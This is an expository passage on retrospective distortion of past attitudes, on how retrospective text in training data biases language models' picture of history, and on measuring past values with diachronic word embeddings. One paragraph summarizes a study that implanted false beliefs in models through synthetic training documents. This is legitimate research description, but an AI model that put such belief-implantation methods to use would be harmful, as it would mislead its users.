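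A change of mind can cause this kind of error even when no outcome has been confirmed. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, and its fate was still unknown when von der Beck and her colleagues studied what people believed about it. They asked the same people on two occasions how likely they considered a hijacking or a technical defect. Average estimates changed substantially between the two occasions, and the estimate for a technical defect moved by 30 percentage points. When some participants tried to reproduce their original answers, the answers they gave were too close to their new opinions.

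People misremember their political attitudes in much the same way. Gregory Markus analysed an American survey of people who were interviewed in both 1973 and 1982. In 1982, interviewers asked them to recall their 1973 positions on issues such as the rights of people accused of crimes. On most issues, their recollections were closer to their current views than to the answers they had given in 1973. In a 2017 study by Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams, people read an argument about spanking children, and many of those who changed their minds remembered their earlier belief as closer to the new one than it had been.

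The same error can make a past majority look like a minority. In YouGov's 2003 polls, an average of 54% of Britons said it was right to take military action in Iraq. When YouGov asked in 2015 what people had thought at the time, only 37% said they had supported it. The polls sampled different people, and some of the 2015 respondents had been children in 2003, but a 17-point gap is large for twelve years of population change.

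People misreport their past votes as well as their past opinions, even though a vote should be easier to remember. John F. Kennedy won just under half of the popular vote in the 1960 presidential election. Soon after his assassination in 1963, about 65% of respondents to a national survey said they had voted for him. Some may have misremembered, and others may have been unwilling to tell an interviewer that they had voted against a murdered president. The two are hard to separate in a survey, but either would mislead a historian who relied on these answers.

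In both cases, the error made past attitudes look closer to present ones. Britons remembered less support than there had been for a war that had since become unpopular, and Americans remembered more votes than had been cast for a president they now mourned. A memoir or interview about the 1960s could easily contain the same kind of error, even though the writer or speaker was there.

### How families retell the Nazi period

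Memories change further when people pass them on. The social psychologist Harald Welzer, with Sabine Moller and Karoline Tschuggnall, interviewed members of forty German families about the Nazi period and published the results in 2002 under a title that means "Grandpa Wasn't a Nazi". They interviewed grandparents, children and grandchildren separately and then brought each family together, so they could compare what the oldest generation said with how the younger ones interpreted it.

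About two-thirds of the stories presented relatives as victims of the regime or as people who had quietly resisted it. In many families, the relatives came across better as the stories passed from one generation to the next, which Welzer called cumulative heroisation. A 91-year-old woman who lived near the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp told the interviewers how she had avoided taking in former prisoners after the liberation, and complained about the Jews among them. Her granddaughter said that her grandmother had hidden people from the Nazis. She seems to have taken this from a story her father told about a different woman.

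The younger relatives generally knew about the Holocaust and did not defend it. Welzer's explanation is that changing the story let them keep loving their grandparents while recognizing how terrible the crimes had been. If this is right, better historical education could increase the distortion within families, because grandchildren who know more about the crimes have more to explain away. The interviews are consistent with this explanation but did not test it, because the researchers had no comparable families who knew less about the crimes.

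Because forty families who agreed to discuss the subject are not a representative sample, Welzer and his colleagues also commissioned a national survey in 2002. About a quarter of respondents said that members of their family had helped persecuted people, and only about 3% said that relatives had been hostile to Jews. In December 1946, by contrast, the American military government used survey answers to classify about two-fifths of the Germans in its zone as antisemites. The questions and populations differ. Germans in 1946 also had reason to be careful about what they told an occupying power, but that caution would have lowered the 1946 figure, so it cannot explain the gap.

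### The illusion of moral decline

The families in Welzer's study excused particular people they loved. In "The illusion of moral decline" (2023), Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert argued that people view the past in general too favourably. They collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming more or less moral. On 84% of the questions, a majority said morality had declined. Surveys from dozens of other countries gave similar results.

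If morality had been falling for seventy years, people's descriptions of those around them should also have become less favourable. Mastroianni and Gilbert checked this with another set of questions, which pollsters had repeated between 1965 and 2020. These questions were about current conditions, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. The year of the survey explained almost none of the variation in the answers, so respondents in 2020 described their contemporaries much as earlier respondents had described theirs, while believing that people had become worse.

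Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion of moral decline by two known tendencies. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad. The unpleasantness of bad memories also tends to fade faster than the pleasantness of good ones, which makes the past look better. If this explanation is right, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know personally, whom they learn about mostly from direct experience, and when they judge the years before they were born, which they cannot remember. Further surveys supported both predictions.

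The main objection is that respondents judge their contemporaries by the standards of their own day. Their ratings would therefore stay level through a real decline if standards fell along with behaviour, or through a real improvement if people became more demanding. Gilbert had contributed to a 2018 study, led by David Levari, that provided evidence for the second possibility. Participants decided which research proposals were unethical, and when the researchers made clearly unethical proposals rarer, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would previously have accepted.

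Questions about specific acts are less open to this objection than questions about moral values in general, though people's idea of respectful treatment may also change. Other measures conflict. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the share of people who said that most others can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. But Mingliang Yuan and colleagues found a slight increase in cooperation among Americans when they combined laboratory experiments from 1956 to 2017. The case against a broad decline in everyday kindness is therefore fairly strong, but the stable ratings alone don't prove that behaviour stayed the same.

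The study's measure of "morality" also did not include support for racial equality or religious tolerance, on which attitudes clearly changed. A person could be right that Americans were as considerate to their neighbours in 1965 as they are now, and still be badly wrong about how willing Americans were then to have neighbours of another race or religion.

### Which way the error runs

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct their past by starting from the present and adjusting for how much they think they have changed. This accounts for several of the errors described above. People who assume they have not changed remember their old opinions as too similar to their current ones. Those who assume there has been a decline, as most of Mastroianni and Gilbert's respondents did, picture the past as better than it was.

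Ross's proposal also implies that people who believe they have improved should remember the past as worse than it was. Ross and Michael Conway had already found this in 1984 in a study of students taking a course that claimed to teach study skills. The course had little effect on the students' grades. Afterwards, the students remembered their initial ratings of their own skills as lower than they had been, while students still on the waiting list remembered theirs more accurately.

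Whole societies can also misrepresent the attitudes of earlier generations. According to a popular story, the Victorians were so prudish that they covered the legs of their pianos. The story comes from an 1839 travel book in which the English writer Frederick Marryat claimed to have seen a piano in little trousers at an American girls' school. British readers at the time enjoyed it as a joke about Americans. Twentieth-century writers, who liked to contrast their own frankness with Victorian repression, presented it as a fact about the Victorians.

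Commemoration can make the past look better or worse, depending on who organises it and why. Yasseri and colleagues describe how national governments created museums, textbooks and holidays to unite their citizens around a common past, an aim that favours victories and heroes. From the 1980s, human rights organisations promoted the remembrance of past abuses and their victims. A reader who took the abuses as typical of everyone's attitudes could form too dark a picture, even if every account were true. Governments also adapted this newer remembrance to their own purposes, so it did not simply replace the older kind.

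Later accounts of past attitudes seem to depend as much on the author's loyalty and distance as on the facts. Accounts tend to be kinder when the author loves the people described or belongs to the same nation, and harsher when the author contrasts earlier people with an enlightened present. An author with no strong view of how things have changed is likely to attribute present attitudes to the past. The evidence for these tendencies comes from experiments, interviews and a few historical cases, and none of the studies counted how often each error occurs in published writing.

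Errors in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel out. A German family might describe its own grandparents as secret opponents of the regime and everyone else's as fanatics. A reader who averaged the two accounts would have no reason to expect the result to match the two-fifths recorded in the 1946 survey.

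## How text of mixed dates biases what a model infers

A language model trained on text of mixed dates can average incompatible accounts in the same way, as in the earlier example of sentences that call King a hero or a troublemaker. How far this average departs from the attitudes of the time depends on how much of the text is retrospective and how much the retellings differ from what people wrote then.

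### The size of the bias

Consider all the statements in a corpus that approve or disapprove of a particular practice in a past era. Let w be the contemporaneous share of those statements, p the approval rate among the contemporaneous ones and q the approval rate among the retrospective ones. A reader who ignores dates and counts every statement equally will estimate approval as

E = wp + (1 − w)q

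Subtracting p gives the error:

E − p = (1 − w)(q − p)

Even when 95% of a corpus is retrospective, the retrospective text does not bias a model's estimate of past approval of a practice if later authors approve of it as often as earlier authors did. If the approval rates differ, the estimate shifts toward the later authors' rate.

The error can be large. In an invented example with w = 0.05, p = 0.20 and q = 0.70, the estimate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.675. About two-thirds of the writers of the time would then seem to have supported a practice that four in five of them opposed.

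Recognising most of the retrospective text helps less than one might expect. Of every 1,000 statements in the example, 50 are contemporaneous and 950 are retrospective. A reader who recognises and discards 90% of the retrospective ones still has 95 of them, nearly twice the number of contemporaneous ones, and estimates approval at about 0.53. If the reader discards a share d of the retrospective statements, the general formula is

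E = [wp + (1 − w)(1 − d)q] / [w + (1 − w)(1 − d)]

With the same numbers, the estimate drops below 0.5 only when d passes 92%, and comes within 0.05 of the true value of 0.20 only when d passes 99.4%.

These calculations treat p as the true approval rate, but it is only the rate among people who wrote. They also count each statement once, but developers sometimes repeat sources they value. The value of w is unknown for real topics.

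### Change between two eras

The same reasoning applies to change over time. If w is the same for an earlier and a later era, and Δ stands for the change from one to the other, then

ΔE = wΔp + (1 − w)Δq

Suppose approval really rose by 40 points, from 0.20 to 0.60, and w is again 0.05. The real rise adds only 2 points to the estimate, and the retellings determine the rest. The numbers in this table are also invented:

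| How later authors treat the two eras | q, earlier era | q, later era | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As alike | 0.70 | 0.70 | +2 points |
| As a sharp contrast | 0.05 | 0.85 | +78 points |
| As a mild decline | 0.75 | 0.65 | −7.5 points |

A uniform retelling hides nearly all of the change. The result would look like temporal flattening, a model's tendency to show less change in attitudes than surveys record. Researchers have measured this tendency in present-day models, though it may have other causes. Authors who contrast a backward past with an enlightened present make the change look nearly twice as large. A story of decline, such as the decline in morality that most Americans reported to pollsters, can make a rise look like a fall.

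The supply of old text also varies from decade to decade, so w probably differs between the two eras. Suppose the approval rate was 0.20 in both eras, and is 0.70 among later authors writing about either one. If contemporaneous statements make up 30% of the text about the earlier era but only 5% about the later one, the estimates are 0.55 and 0.675, a rise of 12.5 points even though approval did not change. A comparison of the 1900s with the 1960s could have this error simply because books from the 1900s are out of copyright.

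### How a retelling misleads

The number q combines errors that arise in different ways. One occurs when the reader attributes a later author's view to the period. A tribute that calls King's 1963 speech magnificent may be entirely true, and it doesn't describe what Americans thought in 1963. But it puts his name and the year near words of admiration, so a model that learns which words occur together could reproduce that admiration when a user asks about 1963.

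An author can also oversimplify the views people held at the time. In May 1963, favourable opinions of King only slightly outnumbered unfavourable ones. "Americans rallied behind King" and "Americans despised King" would both be poor summaries of that result, but a writer could easily choose either to suit a story. Hindsight and faulty memories produce such mistakes too.

Finally, text can bias a model's inferences by covering unrepresentative cases. Accurate biographies of Germans who resisted the Nazis, with none of Germans who went along, would suggest that resistance was common.

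Knowing when a text was written helps with some of these problems more than others. A reader who knows that a tribute dates from 2015 will not mistake its admiration for opinion in 1963. But the date doesn't help the reader correct an oversimplified report unless they also know how authors in 2015 tended to simplify. Contemporaneous text is also unrepresentative, because newspapers reported marches and arrests more than ordinary indifference. Discarding all retrospective text would replace one unrepresentative selection with another, and would also remove the articles that correct popular myths.

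### Mention and endorsement

Someone who writes "King was a troublemaker" endorses that view, while someone who writes "Many people then believed that King was a troublemaker" attributes it to people of the period and may well disagree. A model that only associated King's name with nearby words would treat the two sentences alike. To use the second sentence properly, a model has to track who held the view, when, and whether the writer shares it.

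This distinction can matter more than the date of writing. Let a be the share of retrospective statements that express the author's own view, v the approval rate among them, and r the approval rate that the other retrospective statements attribute to the period. Then

q = av + (1 − a)r

With the invented values a = 2/3, v = 0.90 and r = 0.30, q is 0.70, as before. A reader who used only the statements that attribute a view to the period would estimate approval at 0.30 without dating any texts. That is much closer to 0.20 than the 0.53 from discarding 90% of the retrospective statements. The advantage depends on later reports being roughly right and would disappear if a myth about the period had become standard.

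There is some evidence that models absorb statements even when a label marks them as unreliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. One random string of letters preceded every correct definition, and another preceded every false one. The model did slightly worse on questions about falsely defined aliases than on questions about aliases with no definition, so it had absorbed some of the false content, probably by associating names that appeared together.

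A random string is a much weaker cue than "many people then believed", a phrase that appears often in models' training data. The experiment suggests that, despite a warning, a model can learn to associate words that appear near each other, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary historical prose.

### The incentive to tell eras apart

The most serious objection to the claim that mixed dates bias a model is that the mixture formula assumes the model ignores dates. Training rewards accurate prediction, and a text's date helps predict what it says. A model that learned to recognise contemporaneous text could therefore learn p and q separately instead of merging them.

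In the example, the loss formula given earlier determines how much a model gains by separating the eras. A model that ignores dates predicts approval with a probability of 0.675 everywhere. Its average loss on contemporaneous statements is 0.98, which would fall to 0.50 if it recognised them and predicted 0.20 instead. But only one statement in twenty is contemporaneous, and the loss on the others barely changes, so the overall loss falls by only about 4%, from 0.631 to 0.605. If half the statements were contemporaneous, it would fall by 19%. For attitudes alone, separating the eras therefore reduces the loss least where retrospective text is most dominant.

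Dates also help a model predict spelling, vocabulary and subject matter, so the full incentive to infer them is larger. Thomas and colleagues trained models on single years of web text, and these models lost accuracy even on text from only a few years earlier or later. Cheng and colleagues found that several models were worse at predicting New York Times articles published from early 2020 onward, when the models' web data ended. But that drop shows sensitivity to unfamiliar news, which a model could have without any general ability to tell when a text was written.

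Krasheninnikov and colleagues found more direct support for the objection in the second stage of their experiment. They gave the trained model new definitions with no questions, so the strings were the only clue to reliability. The model learned more from definitions that followed the string previously used before correct ones. The effect was small but statistically significant, and stronger in larger models. So a model can learn to weight statements by the kind of source they come from.

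However, "reliable" in this experiment meant consistent with the rest of the training data. If most text about the 1960s is retrospective, an old newspaper that contradicts the later consensus could look unreliable. A model that had learned to judge sources this way might then discount the best evidence. Nobody seems to have tested this with historical text.

### What models represent about dates

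Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for information about dates in the internal activity of the Llama-2 family of models. They used linear probes, which are simple equations fitted to predict a property from a model's internal numbers. Probes for the publication dates of New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020 explained 56% of the variation in dates for the smallest model and 75% for the largest. Probes for the death dates of historical figures explained 79% to 84%.

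The headlines are the more relevant test because a headline is published soon after it is written, whereas a death year belongs to the period described. But the headlines covered only about a decade. Gurnee and Tegmark also cautioned that a model may not use information that a probe can extract from it.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on historical figures using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words occur near each other. These vectors involve no processing of context, but they explained 42% to 57% of the variation in death years, compared with 78% for the smallest Llama-2 model. The figures' deaths spanned nearly 2,800 years, so placing each person in the right century would have given an almost perfect score. Among people who died in the same century, no method produced a meaningful order.

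The Llama-2 probe's median error was 95 years. With an error of that size, the model could still distinguish medieval people from modern ones, but it could easily confuse the 1870s with the 1960s. A page of prose contains many more clues to its date than a name does, so a model may date documents more accurately. Barenholtz did not repeat the test on headlines.

Other probing work found that models represent the broad order of events more clearly than exact years. In *Concept Incongruence* (2025), correlations between predicted and actual dates fell below 0.3 within five-year spans. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that a model's early layers represent years mostly as numbers, while deeper layers arrange them around a reference point. The models' judgements of distance in time followed the Weber–Fechner law, under which equal intervals seem smaller the further away they are. If the reference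 point is recent, the 1850s and 1880s would be harder to tell apart than the 1990s and 2020s.

Interventions can show that a model uses the information it represents, which probes cannot establish. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer depends on the year. When they stopped the model from passing information about the year to the footballer's name or to the end of the prompt, the model became less likely to name the correct club. They also copied the internal state at the footballer's name from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another. This made the first year's club more likely and the second year's club less likely, with little effect on the probabilities of his other clubs.

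These results, from four models, show that including a year in the prompt can lead a model to give the fact that was true in that year. Niwa and colleagues kept only questions about facts from 2010 to 2020 that the models could already answer, so they did not measure how often models succeed. The years in the prompts also referred to the period described, not to when a text was written.

Niwa and colleagues tested whether a year adds the same adjustment to every subject. A shared adjustment reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the effect was specific to the person or thing in question. This suggests why attitudes could be harder to learn. If they work similarly, a model would have to learn how people regarded King in 1966 from text about him in that year, because it would have no general "1960s" setting that shifts all its answers at once.

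### Why the knowledge may not reach the answer

A model can give a wrong answer even if it correctly identifies the date of every statement. Suppose it has learned that statements from an era approve of a practice 20% of the time and that later statements about the era approve 70% of the time. A user writing in present-day English asks about the practice. The most likely continuation is what a present-day author would write, so the model's estimate is 70%. That is slightly worse than the 67.5% estimate of a reader who ignores dates.

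To answer correctly, the model must treat the older statements as evidence and report, in a present-day voice, what they imply. Historians do this routinely, and a model could learn it from their work. But learning to predict old text well does not by itself teach a model to use that text when answering a question about the past. Asking the model to write as someone from the period is one way around the problem, if it can do so convincingly.

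Models can also recognise more than they can produce. *Chronologic* reports that, for English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930, models had more trouble writing a suitable answer than choosing one. Reasoning models could usually tell that their own answers were weak. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) describes a similar gap in a task unrelated to history. A probe was better than the model's own answers at predicting which words a speaker would stress, even after the researchers recalibrated those answers.

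A model that answers poorly about the past may lack the relevant information or may fail to retrieve it. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found that naming a survey year barely improved models' answers about national values. They point out that the models may still store the relevant information even if a simple instruction doesn't retrieve it.

### Telling retrospective distortion from other causes

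As with King's rating, a model's error about past attitudes could come from retrospective text, sparse data or post-training. The model may also hold a single static picture of each country. These causes predict different patterns of error, so researchers can test for them:

| Cause | Answers about the earlier era | Change between eras | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective text | Close to what later authors write | Too small or too large, depending on the retellings | Alter the retellings and keep all other text the same |
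| Sparse data | Close to a generic guess | Unreliable | Add accurate text about the era, whatever its date |
| Static picture | The same as for other eras | Close to zero | Look for topics on which the model exaggerates change |
| Post-training | Close to what human raters prefer | Depends on the raters | Compare the assistant with its base model |

Errors about famous topics help to distinguish retrospective distortion from sparse data. If sparse data were the cause, errors should be smallest for people such as King, who are written about extensively. Retrospective distortion can be large for those same people if most of the text consists of tributes. Daryani and colleagues doubt that the amount of data alone explains which countries models misplace. Four of the five largest errors concerned Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and most countries in the region have official languages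 with plenty of web text. But little of that text may describe what speakers of those languages believed in 1999.

Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, tried to separate cases where a model knows little about a country from cases where it fails to track how the country changed. They asked each model for a country's response distribution on a survey question without naming a year. They compared the answer with every available survey and kept the three-quarters of cases where it came closest to any one year's results. This removes questions about which a model knows very little, but it does not rule out sparse data on the earlier years, since a model that knew only the most recent survey would pass.

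A model with a static picture gives the same answer for every year, so a static picture cannot explain exaggerated change. Retrospective distortion can exaggerate change on topics where later authors stress the contrast with the past. If a model overstated change on those topics and understated it on others, a static picture would be an unlikely explanation.

Researchers comparing a base model with its assistant version have to present the question to the base model as text to complete, and this difference in format could change the answer. Using the same wording and worked examples for both models would reduce this problem. If the base model already made the error, post-training could not have created it, though it might have made it larger.

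A model's errors can vary with the date of a text for several reasons. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) asked six models to judge temperatures from 702 historical quotations about the weather, mostly in German. Compared with experts' ratings on a scale from −3 to +3, the models' ratings became warmer by 0.13 to 0.34 points for each century closer to the present. This trend explained at most about 5% of the variation in errors. Creanga and Dinu then removed four-digit years and calendar phrases from the quotations, retested four of the models, and got almost the same result.

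They concluded that the models were probably assuming present-day warmth instead of inferring the era correctly. The evidence for this is limited, because the old spellings remained and could have revealed the era. An assumption that ignored the era should also have shifted the models' answers toward warmth about equally for every century. The meaning of weather words may have changed as well. But the experiment did rule out one simple explanation, that the models were responding to the printed dates.

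A similar experiment on attitudes could use an invented country, so that the model has no prior knowledge of it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false claims by training them on synthetic documents, using 40,000 for each claim mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One model that learned that cakes bake at 450 °F used that temperature in code for a smart oven. Models often maintained plausible claims when directly challenged, but held less firmly to claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Most misconceptions about past attitudes are plausible, so they may be just as easy to teach.

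A researcher could write contemporaneous and retrospective documents about the invented country, setting w, p and q in advance, and then ask the model about the country's past. With p at 0.20 and q at 0.70, raising w from 0.05 to 0.25 should lower the answer from 0.675 to 0.575 if the model ignores dates. If the model separates the eras but answers as a present-day author would, the answer should stay near 0.70 at both values of w. If it uses the contemporaneous documents as evidence, the answer should be close to 0.20.

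## Measuring past values from dated text

Researchers can sort old text by when it was written and study each period separately. This keeps later retellings of the 1850s, for example, out of the estimate of that decade's values. Ordinary prose seldom contains anything like an answer to a survey question, so researchers have to infer attitudes from how people used words.

### Word embeddings by decade

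A standard tool for this is the word embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that Barenholtz used to estimate when historical figures died. Words that keep similar company, such as "doctor" and "nurse", get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow, or vector, in a space with many dimensions, and measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

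cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained a separate set of word embeddings for each decade. Their largest English collection was Google Books, with about 850 billion words from 1800 to 1999. They also used the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), which has only about 410 million words but is balanced across genres. In the most widely used of their three methods, each word gets a vector of 300 numbers, which a program adjusts until it predicts, as well as possible, the words up to four places away on either side in that decade's text.

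Nobody can compare these numbers directly across decades. Training starts from random values, so a word can point in different directions in two decades even if people used it in the same way. The problem resembles two accurate maps of a town printed at different angles. Hamilton and colleagues therefore rotated each decade's vectors to fit the next decade's. If W(t) is the table of all word vectors for decade t, the method finds the matrix Q that minimises

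‖W(t)Q − W(t+1)‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

The condition allows rotation and reflection but not stretching, so distances between words within a decade stay the same. After this alignment, the distance between a word's vectors in two decades measures how much its use has changed. The method works best if most words have changed little, since the rotation could otherwise hide some real change.

In *DUKweb*, Tsakalidis, Basile and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to yearly archives of British websites. They did not train these vectors for 1996 to 1999, when the archive was much smaller, because sparse text could have made them noisy.

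Hamilton and colleagues tested their methods on 28 documented changes in meaning. "Broadcast", for instance, once meant scattering seed and later meant transmitting by radio. On Google Books, the best method got the direction of every change right, and 89% of the changes were statistically significant. On the much smaller COHA, the same method got 87.5% right, and only half were significant.

They then listed the ten words that each method ranked as most changed between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged that seven of the best method's ten words had really changed. "Romance" was on its list only because the scanned covers of novels sometimes included advertisements.

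They also proposed two statistical laws: common words change meaning more slowly, and words with several meanings change faster. A later survey, *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), reports that other researchers found the same patterns in control conditions and concluded that the laws were not valid. A regular pattern in decade embeddings can therefore come from the method.

To study attitudes, researchers usually compare words within a decade, which does not require alignment. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes the usual approach. Researchers average the vectors of positive words, such as "good" and "love", and subtract the average of negative ones, such as "bad" and "hate". This gives an axis from bad to good, and the cosine between this axis and the vector for a word such as "foreigners" measures how favourable the word's contexts tend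 to be. The same method works for any pair of opposites, such as male and female.

### Checking embeddings against the census

An embedding yields a score for any word, whether or not the score means anything, so researchers need outside data to check it. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used the United States census. They averaged the vectors of words for men to get m and of words for women to get f, and scored each occupation w by

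b(w) = ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

A positive score means the occupation is closer to the words for women. In embeddings trained on Google News, the scores accounted for 46% of the variation between occupations in the log-scaled share of women in 2015. Occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero.

Garg and colleagues then repeated the test on COHA for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The scores correlated significantly with census data in every decade, and the relationship hardly changed. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12% female, whichever decade the text came from. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved steadily toward zero as more women entered these occupations.

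The census counts workers, though, and doesn't measure attitudes toward them. To separate the two, Garg and colleagues used online participants' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The ratings explained 66% of the variation in the Google News scores, compared with 41% for the actual share of women. When a single regression included both, only the ratings remained significant. The embeddings therefore seem to capture stereotypes more than employment, as a researcher studying attitudes would hope.

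That comparison used present-day text and present-day raters. For earlier attitudes, the best available check was a study in which people rated adjectives as typical of men or women in 1977 and again in 1990. The scores for 230 adjectives in the 1970s and 1990s embeddings correlated significantly with the 1977 and 1990 ratings, respectively.

Garg and colleagues also found that the adjectives associated with women changed most sharply between the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement. In 1910 the adjectives most strongly associated with women were "charming", "placid" and "delicate". No survey from 1910 exists to test that list. The check against 1910 census data makes the list more credible, but that check covered jobs rather than adjectives.

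### Tracking moral sentiment

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used Hamilton and colleagues' vectors to estimate how people judged things morally. The method determines whether a word is morally relevant, whether its associations are good or bad, and which of ten categories, such as fairness or betrayal, fits it best. It relies on the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words that psychologists sorted into the same ten categories and published in 2009.

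For each decade, they averaged the vectors of the dictionary's positive words to get v₊ and of its negative words to get v₋. The probability that a word w is morally positive is then

p(+) = e^(−‖w − v₊‖) / [e^(−‖w − v₊‖) + e^(−‖w − v₋‖)]

If the word w is at a distance of 1.0 from the positive average and 1.2 from the negative one, the probability that w is positive is about 0.55. The probability is 0.5 when w is equally close to both averages.

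By this measure, "slavery" was on the border between good and bad around 1800 and became steadily more negative over two centuries, with a drop around the American Civil War in the 1860s. "Democracy" initially had negative associations, linked to subversion of authority, and later gained positive ones, linked to fairness. Both results match what historians would expect, so they are reassuring but add little to what was already known.

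Xie and colleagues also tested the method more systematically by removing each dictionary word in turn and checking whether the method put it on the correct side. It was right for 90% of words in Google Books text from the 1990s and 80% in COHA, compared with 50% for guessing. The average for all decades since 1800 was 89%. This partly answers the worry that using a 2009 dictionary imposes present-day morality on old books, since most of its words evidently appeared among the same kinds of words in the nineteenth century as they do now.

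The checks against people's opinions were weaker. The scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant about 12,000 words were, but a word such as "dessert" can be pleasant without being morally good. Xie and colleagues also found a visible correspondence between the scores and a 2013 Pew survey on the acceptability of eight topics, including abortion and homosexuality. But eight topics is a small sample, and they compared English books from the 1990s with the views of people in 40 countries about two decades later.

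When Xie and colleagues searched 10,000 common nouns for the largest moral changes, "cheerfulness" and "candour" were among the ten words that had moved furthest toward the negative side since 1800. This may be because writers once used these words mainly to praise someone's character, and such writing later made up less of what publishers printed. That explanation is more plausible than people coming to think of cheerfulness as a vice. The researchers acknowledged that they had no true values to check the search against.

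An embedding also averages across everyone who used a word. In the 1850s, both defenders and opponents of slavery wrote about it, so the score depends partly on which side published more. The embedding doesn't distinguish mentioning a view from endorsing it, so an abolitionist who quotes a slaveholder adds the slaveholder's words to the average. A follow-up, *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021), tries to identify the texts responsible for a change, which could show whether it came from many authors or only a few.

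### When the mix of books changes

The most damaging objection to this research is that the collection of books may have changed along with the attitudes. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) point out that Google Books resembles a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book almost nobody read, and a prolific author counts many times. Most of the volumes came from university libraries, and scientific texts made up a growing share of them during the twentieth century.

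One sign of this is that the capitalised word "Figure", which mostly refers to a diagram, overtook "figure" in the English collection in the 1960s. Pechenick and colleagues found that only the second version of the English fiction collection, from 2012, was largely free of the problem. They concluded that the problem called into question "the vast majority of existing claims" based on Google Books. Because of the same bias, scientific terms dominated Hamilton and colleagues' results for the full collection, so they searched for changed words in fiction.

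A changing mix can create a trend even if no author changes. Suppose novels use a moral word 10 times per million words and scientific works use it twice, in every decade. If science grows from 10% to 50% of the collection, the overall rate changes from

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

to

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.0

The word seems to have lost about a third of its popularity, although novelists and scientists both use it as often as before.

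Statistical tests that shuffle dates do not distinguish a change in values from a change in the kinds of text published. Xie and colleagues found that abstract nouns had gained moral relevance faster than concrete ones. The effect disappeared when they put the decades in random order, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But scientific publishing also grew over those decades, and an effect caused by that growth would have disappeared too.

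The same issue is central to a dispute about mental health. Cognitive distortions are habits of thought, such as expecting the worst, that psychologists associate with depression and anxiety. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) counted phrases typical of such thinking in more than 14 million books from the past 125 years. The phrases became much more common from the 1980s onward and eventually exceeded their levels during the Great Depression and both world wars. Bollen and colleagues suggested that economic change, new technology and social media might be involved.

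The historian Benjamin Schmidt objected that Google had released the 2020 version of its collection with almost no documentation, unlike the 2009 and 2012 versions. A post on the blog New Savanna, *historical language records reveal* (2021), reproduces his criticism. His later letter with two co-authors, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021), attributes the apparent surge to the collection's uncontrolled mix of texts. Novels contain far more conversation and private thought than textbooks, so a collection with a growing share of fiction could show such a surge even if nobody had become more distressed.

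*Reply to Schmidt et al* (Bollen, Ten Thij and colleagues, 2021) maintained that the surge was robust and that the growth of fiction was unlikely to explain it. It also warned against dismissing the whole approach, since books are not cut off from social and psychological change. That point is fair, but the reported surge was strongest in the most recent two decades, where the data are doubtful. Hamilton and colleagues had discarded an earlier version of Google's data for the 2000s because the sampling method had changed. A count within a single genre, using a list of books that others could inspect, would be better evidence for either side.

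Other researchers have tried to address the problem by repeating their analyses on different collections. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* concedes that the bias in book samples may change over time, but reports the same trends in the New York Times and in both fiction and non-fiction. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* describes a similar check, in which most findings held when the researchers used older versions of Google's data. Comparing versions is only a partial safeguard, because successive versions share many books.

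COHA avoids the problem by keeping genres in balance. However, *Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use and learn language* notes that readers' preferences for different genres do change, and that a balanced collection may hide this. A growing share of fiction is a distortion for someone asking whether novelists' attitudes changed, but it may be part of the answer for someone asking what people were reading.

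Reprints cause the same dating errors in Google Books as in the Harvard collection, since new editions can appear again under later years, as Pechenick and colleagues note. If approval of some practice rose from 20% to 60% among new books, but a tenth of the later collection consisted of reprints from the earlier period, the later estimate would be

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56

The measured rise would be 36 points instead of 40. Reprints therefore make the past and present look more alike, the opposite of what a retelling that stresses contrast would do.

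### Fine-tuning a model on each decade's bestsellers

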